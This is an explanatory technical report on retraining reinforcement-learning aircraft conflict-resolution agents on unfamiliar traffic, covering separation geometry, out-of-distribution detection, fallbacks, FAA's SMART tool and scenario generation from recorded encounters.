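# Lifelong learning for aircraft conflict-resolution agents: retraining on unseen traffic situations and validating the result

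## What a conflict-resolution agent does and what lifelong learning would add

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by watching where each one is going and telling pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed before two of them come too close. Since about 2018, researchers have been training neural networks to do the same job in simulation. Such a network, called a conflict-resolution agent, takes the positions and velocities of the aircraft in the area and outputs a manoeuvre that should keep them apart.

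A conflict-resolution agent learns from practice that covers only some of the ways aircraft can meet, so a deployed agent would eventually face traffic unlike anything in its training. Its developers could then retrain it on the new situation, but retraining can damage what the agent already did well. Lifelong learning, also known as continual learning, is the study of how a model can learn from a sequence of new situations and keep its earlier skills. In aviation, developers would also need to check again that the agent is safe after every change to the model.

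### Conflicts and closest approach

In en route airspace, where aircraft cruise between airports, two aircraft must typically stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. (Miles here are nautical miles, and a knot is one nautical mile per hour.) *Review of Deep Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Conflict Resolution* (2022) represents this rule as a flat cylinder around each aircraft. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft are closer than both minimums at the same time. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation that can still be prevented, though usage varies in the literature and the review applies "conflict" to the actual loss of separation.

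Predicting a breach takes two short formulas. Call one aircraft "own aircraft" and the other the intruder. Let r be the intruder's position relative to own aircraft, and v its velocity relative to own aircraft. If both hold their course and speed, the gap between them is smallest at time t, when it equals d:

t = −(r·v) / (v·v)

d = |r + vt|

The dot product r·v is the product of the two east components plus the product of the two north components. If it is negative, the aircraft are getting closer and t is in the future. If the two velocities are identical, v is zero, the first formula is undefined, and the gap never changes.

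Suppose own aircraft flies east at 480 knots. The intruder starts 40 miles east and 36 miles south of it and flies north, also at 480 knots. With east first and north second, r is (40, −36) miles and v is (0, 480) − (480, 0) = (−480, 480) knots. So r·v = −19,200 − 17,280 = −36,480, v·v = 460,800, and t is 0.0792 hours, or 4.75 minutes. By then the relative position has shifted by (−38, 38) miles to (2, 2), and the aircraft pass 2.8 miles apart. If they are at the same level, this is a conflict. If neither aircraft manoeuvres, they will be within 5 miles of each other for about 44 seconds.

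Modest changes to the case move the answer a good deal:

| Change | Closest approach | Time until then | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 miles | 4.75 min | Yes |
| Intruder flies at 420 knots | 0.8 miles | 5.1 min | Yes |
| Intruder flies at 540 knots | 6.0 miles | 4.4 min | No |
| Intruder heads 30° west of north | 11.2 miles | 3.8 min | No |
| Own aircraft turns 10° left at once | 1.9 miles | 5.2 min | Yes |
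| Own aircraft turns 10° right at once | 7.5 miles | 4.3 min | No |

The last two rows give a simple example of the resolution problem. The intruder will cross ahead of own aircraft, so own aircraft can pass safely behind it with a small right turn, but a small left turn makes the conflict worse.

Suppose a third aircraft is 8 miles south of own aircraft, flying east at the same speed. It poses no threat while the two stay parallel. But if own aircraft makes the 10-degree right turn that solved the two-aircraft case, the gap between them drops below 5 miles in a little over two minutes, creating a second conflict. A 20-degree left turn would avoid both conflicts, passing 6.5 miles from the first intruder, but an agent that had only met one intruder at a time would have had little reason to prefer it.

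The whole arrangement (relative position, headings, speeds, climbs or descents, number of aircraft) is called the conflict geometry. Little of it can be inferred from the time to closest approach alone. An intruder 76 miles ahead, two miles to one side and flying west at 480 knots also reaches its closest point after 4.75 minutes, as does one 9.5 miles ahead, two miles to one side and flying east at 360 knots. The first encounter is head-on and the second is an overtaking one, and the closing speed is eight times higher in the first.

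Whether a conflict geometry is new to an agent depends on what the agent was trained on. If it was trained on crossings at many different speeds, a crossing intruder at 420 knots is familiar, but an overtaking encounter may be new.

### How an agent learns to resolve conflicts

Reinforcement learning trains the agent by trial and error, without giving it the correct manoeuvre. The agent tries a manoeuvre, a program scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring choices more likely.

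*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, a trained model that would run on board an aircraft. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of the situation that here covers its own aircraft and the three nearest others. It then picks one of 27 actions, which combine three options each for heading, speed and flight level. A simulator calculates where each aircraft is a moment later and returns the new state with a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. The rule that leads from state to action is called the policy. In a neural network, the policy is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

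One run through a traffic situation is an episode. Training repeats episodes over and over, with the aim of raising the total reward across an episode rather than the reward of the next step alone. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Many methods therefore estimate a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The basic update, as the review gives it, is

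Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small step size. The bracket is the difference between what the agent got (plus what it can still expect) and what it had predicted. If the agent valued a right turn at 50, and the turn ended the episode with a reward of 80, a step size of 0.1 would raise the value to 53.

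The reward reflects the designer's judgement of what makes a good manoeuvre. Pham, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Conflict Resolution in Dense Traffic Scenarios*, penalised any manoeuvre that left the agent's own aircraft within 5 miles of another. A manoeuvre that cleared all the traffic earned up to 100 points, and earned fewer the further its turns were from where the conflict would have occurred. Their agent chose when to leave the original track and where to turn back towards it. An actor network proposed the turn-back point and shifted it in up to ten small steps, and a critic network estimated the value of each shift.

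An agent trained like this can be fast and capable. In their densest simulated traffic, Li and colleagues report a 94.1% success rate and about 59% fewer near mid-air collisions than the next-best method. But the agent's weights reflect only the states it encountered in training, and its input is also limited. Li and colleagues' agent receives no information about a fourth nearby aircraft. Pham and colleagues' agent has a fixed input of 73 numbers, enough for 15 aircraft in all, so it cannot include a sixteenth.

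### Three ways to handle new experience

The simplest arrangement is a frozen model, whose weights developers fix after training and leave unchanged in service. Its answers still vary with the traffic, but its policy stays the same. Pham and colleagues wanted this property for air traffic control, so that the same conflict would always produce the same recommendation unless somebody retrained the model. Freezing the model also makes testing worthwhile, because the version in use is the one that passed the tests.

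With offline retraining, the model in service stays frozen while developers collect situations that it handled badly or that were new to it. They train a copy away from live traffic, test it, and release it as a new frozen version. The agent changes only at each release, so developers have time between releases to find out how the last round of training affected it.

Online learning removes the gap because the agent's weights change while it works, in response to the traffic it handles. It could adapt to a new route structure, for example, within hours. But yesterday's test results then describe a policy that has since changed, which is one reason regulators are warier of online learning than of retraining on the ground. The algorithm also learns partly from its mistakes, so a live conflict is a bad place to train it.

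Li and colleagues describe their policy as "online-learned", meaning that the agent gathers its own experience in the simulator during training. The term can be confusing because the agent's weights do not change once it is in service.

Lifelong learning can use either offline retraining or online learning, and it extends a single round of retraining to a sequence. An agent might train on an overtaking encounter, then on a climbing intruder, then on a new mix of slow and fast aircraft. After each round, it has to perform well on the new situation and all the earlier ones. Plain retraining does not guarantee this, and a network can abruptly lose old skills when it trains on something new, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A fair test of a lifelong-learning agent would therefore need at least three measurements: its performance on the new geometry before the update, its performance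 on that geometry afterwards, and any change in its performance on the old geometries.

### The self-evolving claim of 2019

Early work already expressed the hope that a learning agent would adapt to new situations by itself. When Pham and colleagues presented their agent at the ATM Seminar, a US–European research meeting on air traffic management, they criticised mathematical conflict solvers for being unable to develop when they met non-standard scenarios. They wrote that a learning algorithm "can self-evolve when being exposed to unseen scenarios". Their experiments tested something narrower than the lifelong learning this suggests.

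All the training and test traffic came from one scenario generator. It placed own aircraft and an intruder on a collision-prone course in a flat, circular airspace with a radius of 50 miles, 4 to 8 minutes before closest approach. Up to 13 other aircraft flew around them, none initially in conflict with own aircraft. All aircraft flew at 400 knots. Only own aircraft manoeuvred, and only by turning. The simulator added random noise to the points where the aircraft turned, at four levels from zero to 10%, to imitate effects such as wind and measurement error.

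Pham and colleagues tested the agent after every 500 rounds of training on 4,800 random scenarios, 200 from each of 24 groups that differed in time to closest approach and crossing angle. Scores levelled off after about 1,500 rounds with little noise and about 2,000 with more. A manoeuvre counted as a success if it earned more than 40 of the 100 points. By that measure, without noise, the trained agent resolved about 99% of conflicts with two aircraft and about 98% with fifteen. At the highest noise level, it resolved 91% with two aircraft and 81% with fifteen.

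These results are respectable and show that the agent had learned something more general than a list of answers, but the "unseen" test scenarios were new draws from the same generator used in training. Every aircraft flew at 400 knots, so none could catch up with another on the same heading, and the agent never met the overtaking case above in training or testing. It also never met a climbing intruder or a scenario that began with own aircraft in two conflicts at once. The agent's evolving took place during ordinary training. The team never retrained the finished agent on a new kind of encounter and then checked both the new skill and the old ones.

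Pham and colleagues suggested two ways to retrain the agent from use but tested neither. Experience from practical operation could be added to the replay memory, the store of past trials from which the algorithm draws its training batches, to keep the model up to date. Controllers could also accept or reject the agent's proposals, and the agent could learn from their decisions. The replay memory had a fixed capacity and discarded older samples to make room for new ones. Pham and colleagues considered this an advantage because it clears out stale data, but it might be a drawback for an agent that must keep its old skills.

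One small result suggests why new geometries deserve separate tests. In the example solutions that the paper plots, the agent always turned right. Pham and colleagues recognised this as a local optimum, a strategy that scores well without being the best available. They thought a plausible cause was that left and right turns were about equally good in their scenarios. Such a preference does little harm where the two directions are equivalent, but it could do more in airspace where parallel traffic tends to be on the right. An average score over symmetrical traffic would not reveal that risk.

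### What is in service in late 2026

On 21 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington, D.C. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART combines about 200 streams of data on weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing, and identifies likely congestion so that staff can consider new schedules and routes hours or days in advance.

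The conflicts that SMART is meant to identify are mostly clashes between plans, such as too many flights due at one place at one time, or an airline schedule that the weather will upset. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, can mislead a reader who has conflict resolution in mind, because it says the tool will "identify potential conflicts before they occur". But it also calls the tool a "planning layer" and leaves separation to controllers. In the contract announcement, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), FAA administrator Bryan Bedford speaks of thousands of "scheduling conflicts" that end up as delays, and the text describes SMART as coordinating schedules and trajectories before aircraft depart.

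*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act on them. This process involves too many people to handle a conflict 4.75 minutes away, which it was not designed to do. The benefits the FAA reports are also typical of flow planning: 180 flights were rerouted, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. On 10 November the agency announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en route centres. SMART plans traffic flows, and human controllers still resolve conflicts between aircraft.

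It is harder to tell whether SMART retrains itself. According to the fact sheet, it continuously updates its forecasts and recommendations as conditions change through the day, but a model with fixed weights would also do this if given new weather data. Neither the fact sheet nor the contract announcement mentions changing the model's weights in service or a schedule for retraining.

In a letter of 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA which AI models SMART uses, how it had validated them, and how it records whether staff accept or override a recommendation (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Such a record would also be useful for retraining. The lawmakers asked the FAA to pause the tool in the meantime. The nationwide expansion came 50 days into what they had understood to be a 90-day evaluation, and Ryan notes that the FAA did not address their questions about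 testing and training in its announcement.

No air traffic tool in service is publicly known to retrain itself, and the most prominent new one does not do the job of a conflict-resolution agent. Something closer may come from drones. Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale* describes a company developing a "digital air traffic controller" to keep drones apart as their numbers grow. For airliners, Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that learned conflict resolution still needed extensive technical and safety validation before it could be used in operation.

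## Recognising traffic the agent was not trained for

Pham and colleagues tested their agent on new samples from the generator that produced its training traffic. Other researchers have changed the traffic between training and testing. Some agents do badly in the new traffic, and others do better than in the traffic they trained on.

### Performance outside the training traffic

Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, varied how crowded the airspace was. They simulated drones over a city, in a disc of airspace 1.62 miles in radius with 16 layers, each 50 feet high. Most drones cruised straight ahead within a layer and never gave way. The agent controlled the about 5% that were climbing or descending to another layer, and had to keep them at least 50 metres from the drones in every layer they crossed.

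Groot and colleagues trained three agents, one each at 25, 300 and 2,000 drones per square mile. They tested all three at six densities from 25 to 300, or about 200 to 2,500 drones in the disc at once. The agent trained at the lowest density did not cope with the denser tests. Its climbs and descents also took longer as density rose, which fits a tactic of waiting in a quiet layer until the next one clears. That tactic would not work in dense traffic, where no layer is quiet. The other two agents performed similarly up to 150 drones per square mile. Above that, the one trained at 2,000 had fewer losses of separation, probably because it had practised more conflicts with several drones at a time.

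Moving an agent from dense to thin traffic did little harm in this experiment, but the reverse did a lot. There may be a limit to how thin the traffic can get, because the losses of separation of the agent trained at 2,000 drones per square mile became more severe again at 25 and 50. Groot and colleagues call for more research into why.

Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, changed the layout of the routes. Their agent gives speed instructions to air taxis and similar aircraft that can hover. It trained on two straight routes that cross at a random angle, and Aziz and Wei then ran it on three layouts it had never seen. These are the averages per episode for their best network, with the time in loss of separation summed over all pairs of aircraft:

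| Layout | Near mid-air collisions | Seconds in loss of separation |
|---|---|---|
| Two crossing routes (training) | 0.005 | 1,016 |
| Three routes that merge | 0.001 | 30 |
| Three merging routes, then a four-way crossing | 0.000 | 97 |
| Random routes with a bend | 0.003 | 1,569 |

The two merging layouts were new to the agent but easier than the training layout, because every aircraft had the same desired speed of 110 knots. In training, desired speeds ranged from 60 to 120 knots, so aircraft caught up with each other more often. The averages understate how hard the bent routes were, because those episodes had at most 10 aircraft and the training episodes had up to 20. With seven or more aircraft present, time in loss of separation was 3,626 seconds on the bent routes, compared with 1,120 seconds on the training layout with six to ten aircraft. Aziz and Wei think part of the difference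 arises because the agent can only change speed.

They also trained a deeper network. On the training layout, it spent slightly less time in loss of separation than the first network (899 seconds against 1,016), but where three routes merge it spent far more (713 against 30). A developer who compared the networks only on that measure and only on training traffic would have picked the wrong one. Near mid-air collisions were a better warning sign, because the deeper network already had more of them on the training layout (0.040 per episode against 0.005).

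Some recent results don't bear on whether an agent can recognise unfamiliar traffic, because the agent was tested on the same kind of traffic it was trained on. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that issues small turns in bursts, and a program merges each burst into a single realistic instruction. The training and test scenarios came from the same random process, with two aircraft in one artificial sector, and the agent recorded one loss of separation in 100 test episodes.

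### Measuring how unfamiliar a conflict is

The most direct method is to compare a new conflict with the training data. Developers describe every conflict by the same few features, such as the relative speed of the aircraft, the angle between their headings and the number of aircraft nearby. They then calculate how far the new conflict lies from the training conflicts.

Suppose an agent trained on crossing traffic. In its training conflicts, the relative speed averages 680 knots with a standard deviation of 120, and the angle between headings averages 100 degrees with a standard deviation of 30. For a new conflict, subtract the average from each feature and divide by the standard deviation. This gives two scores, z₁ and z₂, and the simplest distance is √(z₁² + z₂²). However, the two features tend to rise together, because aircraft that meet nearly head-on close faster. The Mahalanobis distance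 allows for this through the correlation ρ between them:

D = √[(z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)]

With own aircraft at 480 knots and a correlation of 0.9, three new conflicts compare as follows:

| New conflict | Simple distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 90° crossing, relative speed 638 knots | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Overtaking on the same heading, relative speed 120 knots | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 130° crossing, relative speed 560 knots | 1.4 | 4.5 |

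The overtaking conflict stands out on both measures, but the last conflict stands out only on the second. A relative speed of 560 knots and an angle of 130 degrees are each ordinary for this agent, but they can only occur together if the intruder flies at about 114 knots, which no airliner does in cruise.

A distance like this depends on the choice of features. The aircraft flying parallel to own aircraft that turned a simple right turn into a second conflict changes neither the relative speed nor the angle of the original pair, so a detector with only these two features would treat the situation as familiar. According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a non-binding report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the Swiss company Daedalean, reducing data to a few parameters can show that the data are wrong, but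 not that they are right. Adding parameters helps up to a point, but many statistical methods work poorly in high dimensions, and people choose parameters according to their own biases.

Developers can also detect unfamiliar traffic without hand-picked features, by measuring how much several trained models disagree. They train a handful of networks on the same task, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the data. The networks give similar answers in situations where training data was plentiful, but their answers can differ elsewhere. If five networks put the chance of a loss of separation at 2%, 3%, 2%, 4% and 3%, the conflict is probably familiar. If they put it at 5%, 60%, 20%, 90% and 35%, it probably is not, and the average of 42% deserves little trust.

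Dropout sampling produces a similar spread from a single network. A program switches off a random subset of the network's units, records the output, and repeats this many times with different subsets. This takes less computation than training several networks, but it can underestimate uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, combined the two methods in a simulated robot that avoids pedestrians. They ran five networks 20 times each, which took 32 milliseconds per decision, and added up the variance of the predicted collision risk over the robot's possible moves. The total rose from 0.36 in familiar conditions to 0.82 when they added noise to the robot's observations, 1.37 when they hid the pedestrian's velocity, 1.93 when they dropped a fifth of the observations, and 2.41 when they hid the pedestrian's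 position.

Someone must still choose how much disagreement should raise an alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes this choice for a robot that picks, places, pulls and pushes objects. The robot's networks sometimes gave very high values to impossible requests, such as picking up a table. However, the variance among their values was about ten times as large for these requests as for familiar ones, so a threshold could be set between the two, such as 0.06 for pushing and 0.12 for placing. Aircraft conflicts may not separate as clearly, because crossings range continuously from slightly unusual to very unusual.

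The threshold may also need resetting after every retraining. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found that, contrary to expectation, uncertainty estimates from state-of-the-art methods did not fall steadily as the training data grew. Its experiments used simple classification networks, so the effect may differ for a conflict-resolution agent, but it is easy to check for.

Developers can also track how a situation unfolds. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) uses a second model that learns how one state normally leads to the next, and bases the alarm on how badly this model reconstructs what happened. A statistical procedure called conformal prediction sets the alarm level to guarantee a true positive rate, the share of unfamiliar cases that the detector catches, but this guarantee alone does not limit false alarms.

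### Signs that appear afterwards

Outcome signals, such as a smaller miss distance than predicted, arrive later than these measures but can reveal a problem in a conflict that looked familiar. In the first example of this report, a 10-degree right turn should let the aircraft pass 7.5 miles apart. Suppose that prediction errors in familiar traffic have a standard deviation of 0.4 miles. If the aircraft pass 5.9 miles apart, they have kept the required separation but are four standard deviations closer than predicted. Something was missing from the prediction, perhaps a strong wind or a turn by the intruder.

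Repeated commands to the same pair of aircraft suggest that the first manoeuvre did not work, but the count is only informative when compared with the agent's usual rate. Carvell and colleagues' avoidance agent averaged 81 instructions per half-hour episode with two aircraft, even in the same kind of traffic it had trained on.

Where controllers see the agent's proposals before they take effect, overrides are probably the most informative signal, because each one means an expert disagreed with the agent. They are also hard to interpret, since a controller may reject a safe turn simply because another suits the next sector better. Recording a short reason with each override would help to separate these cases from real failures.

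A signal of this kind appears only when something goes visibly wrong or somebody objects. If the agent resolves a new geometry smoothly, or by luck, the outcomes will not show that the geometry was new.

### The module of Guo, Brittain and Wei

Dropout and artificial noise can also improve the agent's decisions as it makes them. In *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) built a module that does this and can be attached to a trained agent without retraining it. The module does not raise an alarm when traffic is unfamiliar.

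The agent tells simulated Airbus A320s to slow down, hold speed or accelerate, once every 12 seconds. Its inputs include each aircraft's position, speed, acceleration and heading, all scaled from 0 to 1. At each decision, the module makes several copies of these inputs and adds a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to each value in the copies, keeping the results between 0 and 1. It then runs each copy through the network repeatedly, with different units switched off each time. For each copy, the shares of runs that select each action form a probability distribution.

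Guo and colleagues give two rules for choosing an action from these distributions. Majority vote takes the action that wins most often. Minimum entropy takes the most frequent action from the copy whose runs agree most. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, is zero when all runs agree and about 1.58 bits when they split evenly among three actions.

The vote and the minimum-entropy rule can select different actions. Suppose there are three copies with ten runs each. In the first, six runs select slowing down and four select holding speed. In the second, five select slowing down, four holding speed and one accelerating. In the third, nine select accelerating and one holding speed. Slowing down wins the vote, with 11 of the 30 runs and two of the three copies. But the third copy has the lowest entropy, at 0.47 bits against 0.97 for the first and 1.36 for the second, so the minimum-entropy rule would accelerate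 the aircraft. This is a little worrying in unfamiliar traffic, where runs can agree and all be wrong.

Guo and colleagues trained the agent on a simple route layout and tested it on three more complex ones, B, C and D. Higher scores mean safer performance, and each is an average of 50 simulations:

| Layout | No module | Noise only | Dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
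| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

With both parts switched on, the module raised the score by 7% to 16%, but this was never the best option, and in layouts C and D it did worse than either part alone. The gains were largest in dense traffic. When aircraft entered layout C every 2.6 to 3 minutes, the score rose from 18.80 to 29.20. In the sparse traffic of layout B, it rose only from 27.40 to 27.83.

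It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from handling unfamiliar layouts better. The simulation also added noise to the agent's readings, from the same range the module uses (−0.1 to 0.1), so some of the gain may come from smoothing out sensor noise, which would help on familiar routes too. A test on the training layout with the same noise would separate the two effects.

### Missed cases and false alarms

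A detector can mistake a new situation for a familiar one. Lütjens and colleagues trained their robot among pedestrians who cooperate in avoiding a collision, then tested it among pedestrians who do not. The measured uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that dropout may have underestimated the uncertainty, or that the behaviour was closer to the training data than it seemed, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when far away. Similarly, an intruder aircraft about to turn has the same position and velocity as one that will fly straight on, so a detector that uses only the current state cannot tell them apart.

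Bad position data can also hide a dangerous geometry. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, took a drone agent trained on accurate satellite positions and distorted its inputs in the most misleading direction. Drones on a collision course then appeared safely apart. A detector given the same distorted positions would have no basis for raising an alarm.

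The detector can also make the opposite error and raise an alarm over a rare case that the agent handles well. Any detector of new layouts should flag Aziz and Wei's merging routes, but their agent spent far less time in loss of separation there than on its training routes.

False alarms can swamp the real ones even when the detector is good, because truly new geometries are rare. Suppose a region has 10,000 conflicts a month, of which 20 involve a geometry that is new to the agent. These invented figures show what happens at three alarm thresholds:

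| Threshold | New cases caught | Familiar cases that raise an alarm | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 of 20 | 5% | 499 | 4% |
| Medium | 18 of 20 | 2% | 200 | 8% |
| High | 12 of 20 | 0.1% | 10 | 55% |

At the medium threshold, the detector correctly classifies 98% of familiar conflicts and 90% of new ones, but only one in twelve of its alarms is for a new conflict. If two such detectors made independent errors, requiring both to agree would catch 16 of the 20 new cases and raise about four false alarms. In practice, both would probably use the same positions and speeds, and would often be wrong about the same conflicts.

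The right threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm only saves the conflict for later study, 218 alarms a month are manageable, and a low threshold makes sense because it misses little. If an alarm interrupts a controller, most of those 218 interruptions would be unnecessary.

### Retrain, restrict or hand over

Developers can first replay the flagged situation in a simulator to check whether the agent fails. If it copes, no change is needed. If it fails because of inaccurate input, correcting the input can be enough. Zongo and Wei assumed worst-case errors in the drones' satellite positions and moved the reported positions of each pair closer together before passing them to the agent. With an assumed error of up to 30 metres per drone, for instance, two drones reported 150 metres apart along one axis would appear 90 metres apart, inside the 100-metre minimum. The correction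 cut near mid-air collisions by 90%. Overriding the agent's actions with a hand-written safety rule, based on the same worst-case positions, made almost no difference.

If the geometry itself is the problem, the quickest remedy is to hand the conflict to a controller. People can reason about situations that nobody prepared for, and the agent needs no changes. But a controller who has not been following the conflict needs time to understand it, and in the first example there were only 4.75 minutes to begin with. At the medium threshold above, the region's controllers would also receive about seven handovers a day, nearly all unnecessary.

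A geometric method can take over without that delay. It calculates a manoeuvre directly from positions and velocities, so it doesn't depend on training data. Groot and colleagues compared their agents with a geometric method that makes the smallest velocity change needed to avoid the conflict. At 25 drones per square mile, the geometric method had 2.6 losses of separation per 1,000 climbs or descents, against 5.0 for an agent trained at that density. At 300, the geometric method had 35.0 and the agent 24.5. Between those densities, the method with fewer losses changed more than once. A geometric fallback therefore looks most promising for a single intruder at an unusual speed or angle, and least promising when the traffic is unusually dense.

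Cima and colleagues doubt that a monitor with a fallback can replace assurance of the agent itself. The monitor may need to be as complex as the agent to recognise danger, and switching from the agent to the fallback can cause behaviour that is hard to analyse. The fallback also needs a safe state, and an airliner in cruise cannot brake to a standstill as a taxiing aircraft usually can.

Developers can also narrow the operational design domain, the declared conditions under which the agent may work. They might exclude intruders slower than 250 knots, or sectors with more than 15 aircraft. This suits gaps that they can describe in advance with easily measured quantities, and it replaces a statistical guess about novelty with a plain rule. However, somebody must still handle the excluded traffic, and an aircraft may cross the domain's boundary halfway through a conflict.

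Retraining is worthwhile when the same kind of case recurs, the agent performs measurably worse in it, and there are enough examples to learn from. If 15 of the 20 new conflicts in the hypothetical month involve the same slow type of aircraft, it would be wasteful to keep handing them over indefinitely. The agent would have little to learn from 20 different conflicts, and an update could still weaken its earlier skills and would require a full round of tests. When developers retrain the agent, Groot and colleagues' results support using traffic well beyond the case that prompted the update.

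Developers can also use these remedies in sequence. A restriction or a handover can take effect at once, so they can keep it in place while they retrain and test the agent, then lift it when the new version has passed its tests. Guo and colleagues suggest using their module to make the old agent safer until it has adapted.

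## Turning new encounters into training scenarios

A recording of a new conflict shows only how one manoeuvre turned out. Reinforcement learning depends on comparing that outcome with what would have happened if the controller had, for example, turned the other aircraft or acted a minute later.

Loading the recording into a simulator lets the agent try the alternatives, but always from the same starting positions. Groot, Leto and colleagues (2024), in *BlueSky-Gym*, warn that agents trained on a fixed set of scenarios often memorise a sequence of actions. Their free training environments for air traffic therefore generate every case at random, within limits such as the number of aircraft and the size of the airspace. Developers who want an agent to learn from one new conflict similarly need to turn that conflict into a set of related ones.

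### Reconstructing the encounter

In *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) built a simulated copy of the airspace managed from the London Area Control Centre. They can draw on records of more than 20 million flights. A tracking system supplies each aircraft's position, altitude, heading and speed about every 6 seconds, during which an airliner at 480 knots travels 0.8 nautical miles. The team adds flight plans, timestamped controller instructions and hourly wind estimates.

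The controller's instructions matter as much as the aircraft's positions, because if the controller slowed one of the aircraft, its recorded track already includes the solution. To recover the original problem, developers have to remove the instruction and simulate how the aircraft would have flown without it, so this part of the reconstruction is an estimate.

Researchers without access to such records can use ADS-B signals, in which aircraft broadcast their own positions, but these are noisy. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) used 31 days of ADS-B data and discarded every track with more than 20% of its altitude reports missing, a jump in altitude, or an excessive rate of climb or descent. It filled smaller gaps by linear interpolation. These filters are sensible for ordinary traffic but could also delete the unusual encounter that prompted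 the retraining, so researchers should check what they remove.

### Rebuilding it in a simulator

Many conflict-resolution studies use BlueSky, a free simulator from Delft University of Technology. *BlueSky ATC Simulator Project* (Hoekstra and Ellerbroek, 2016) describes its scenarios as plain text files of time-stamped commands that create and control aircraft. A developer can change an aircraft's speed by editing one line. BlueSky can also convert ADS-B signals into commands and use BADA, a set of aircraft performance models from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol.

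BlueSky can also create conflicts without a recording. *Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution with Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used a BlueSky function to place a new drone on a conflicting course with an existing one. The conflict angle was a multiple of 45 degrees plus a random variation, and the conflict began 15 seconds later.

Before changing a reconstructed encounter, developers should run it with the original instructions and compare the result with the recording. Pepper and colleagues did this for 31 training exercises from NATS, the main British air traffic control provider. Trainee controllers had run each exercise 32 times in the NATS simulator. The team gave the same instructions to the aircraft in their own simulator and measured the position errors every 6 seconds. Instructors had suggested that errors below 2.5 miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically would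 hardly affect the conflicts. The average errors in all 31 exercises were well below both limits, but those limits would be far too loose for a conflict with little margin for error.

### One merge becomes thousands

Suppose three aircraft at the same level fly at 480 knots towards a waypoint where their routes merge, and then continue east. Aircraft A comes from the west. B joins from the north side and C from the south side, each at 30 degrees to A's route. B would reach the waypoint 30 seconds after A, and C 50 seconds after B. For two aircraft at the same speed V, the closest approach is

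d = V T cos(θ/2)

where T is the time between their arrivals and θ is the angle at which the second one joins. This ignores the time they take to turn. A and B would pass 3.9 miles apart, and B and C 6.4 miles apart. In the recording, a controller briefly slows B so that it arrives 10 seconds later. Both gaps become 40 seconds, and both pairs pass 5.2 miles apart.

The same 10-second delay fails after small changes to the encounter:

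| Change | Closest approach | Loss of separation? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 miles | No |
| C arrives 10 seconds earlier | 3.9 miles | Yes, B and C |
| B joins at 60° | 4.6 miles | Yes, A and B |
| 60-knot wind from the east, same arrival times | 4.5 miles | Yes, both pairs |
| C flies at 510 knots, same arrival time | Below 5 miles 40 seconds after C joins, and falling | Yes, B and C |

If C arrives 10 seconds earlier, delaying B alone cannot work. The two gaps must each be at least 38.8 seconds, or 77.6 seconds in total, but A and C are only 70 seconds apart. The agent would have to delay C as well, or turn one of the aircraft. Training only on the recording would not require the agent to learn either response.

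The family has ten quantities to vary: three approach angles, three speeds, two gaps between arrivals, and the speed and direction of the wind. Combining five values of each gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, variants. Pepper and colleagues' simulator runs a single sector at about 50 times real time, so a ten-minute encounter takes 12 seconds and simulating every variant would take 3.7 years. Simulating 10,000 random variants would take 33 hours.

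Random sampling also covers each quantity more finely. A grid might try gaps between A and C of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 seconds, and would have no cases close to 77.6 seconds, where delaying B alone stops working. Ten thousand random draws over the same range would put about 250 cases in every second. If 3% of the 10,000 variants end in a loss of separation, the standard error of that estimate is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000), or 0.17 percentage points, however many quantities vary. Developers can also stop early or add draws later, which is awkward with a grid.

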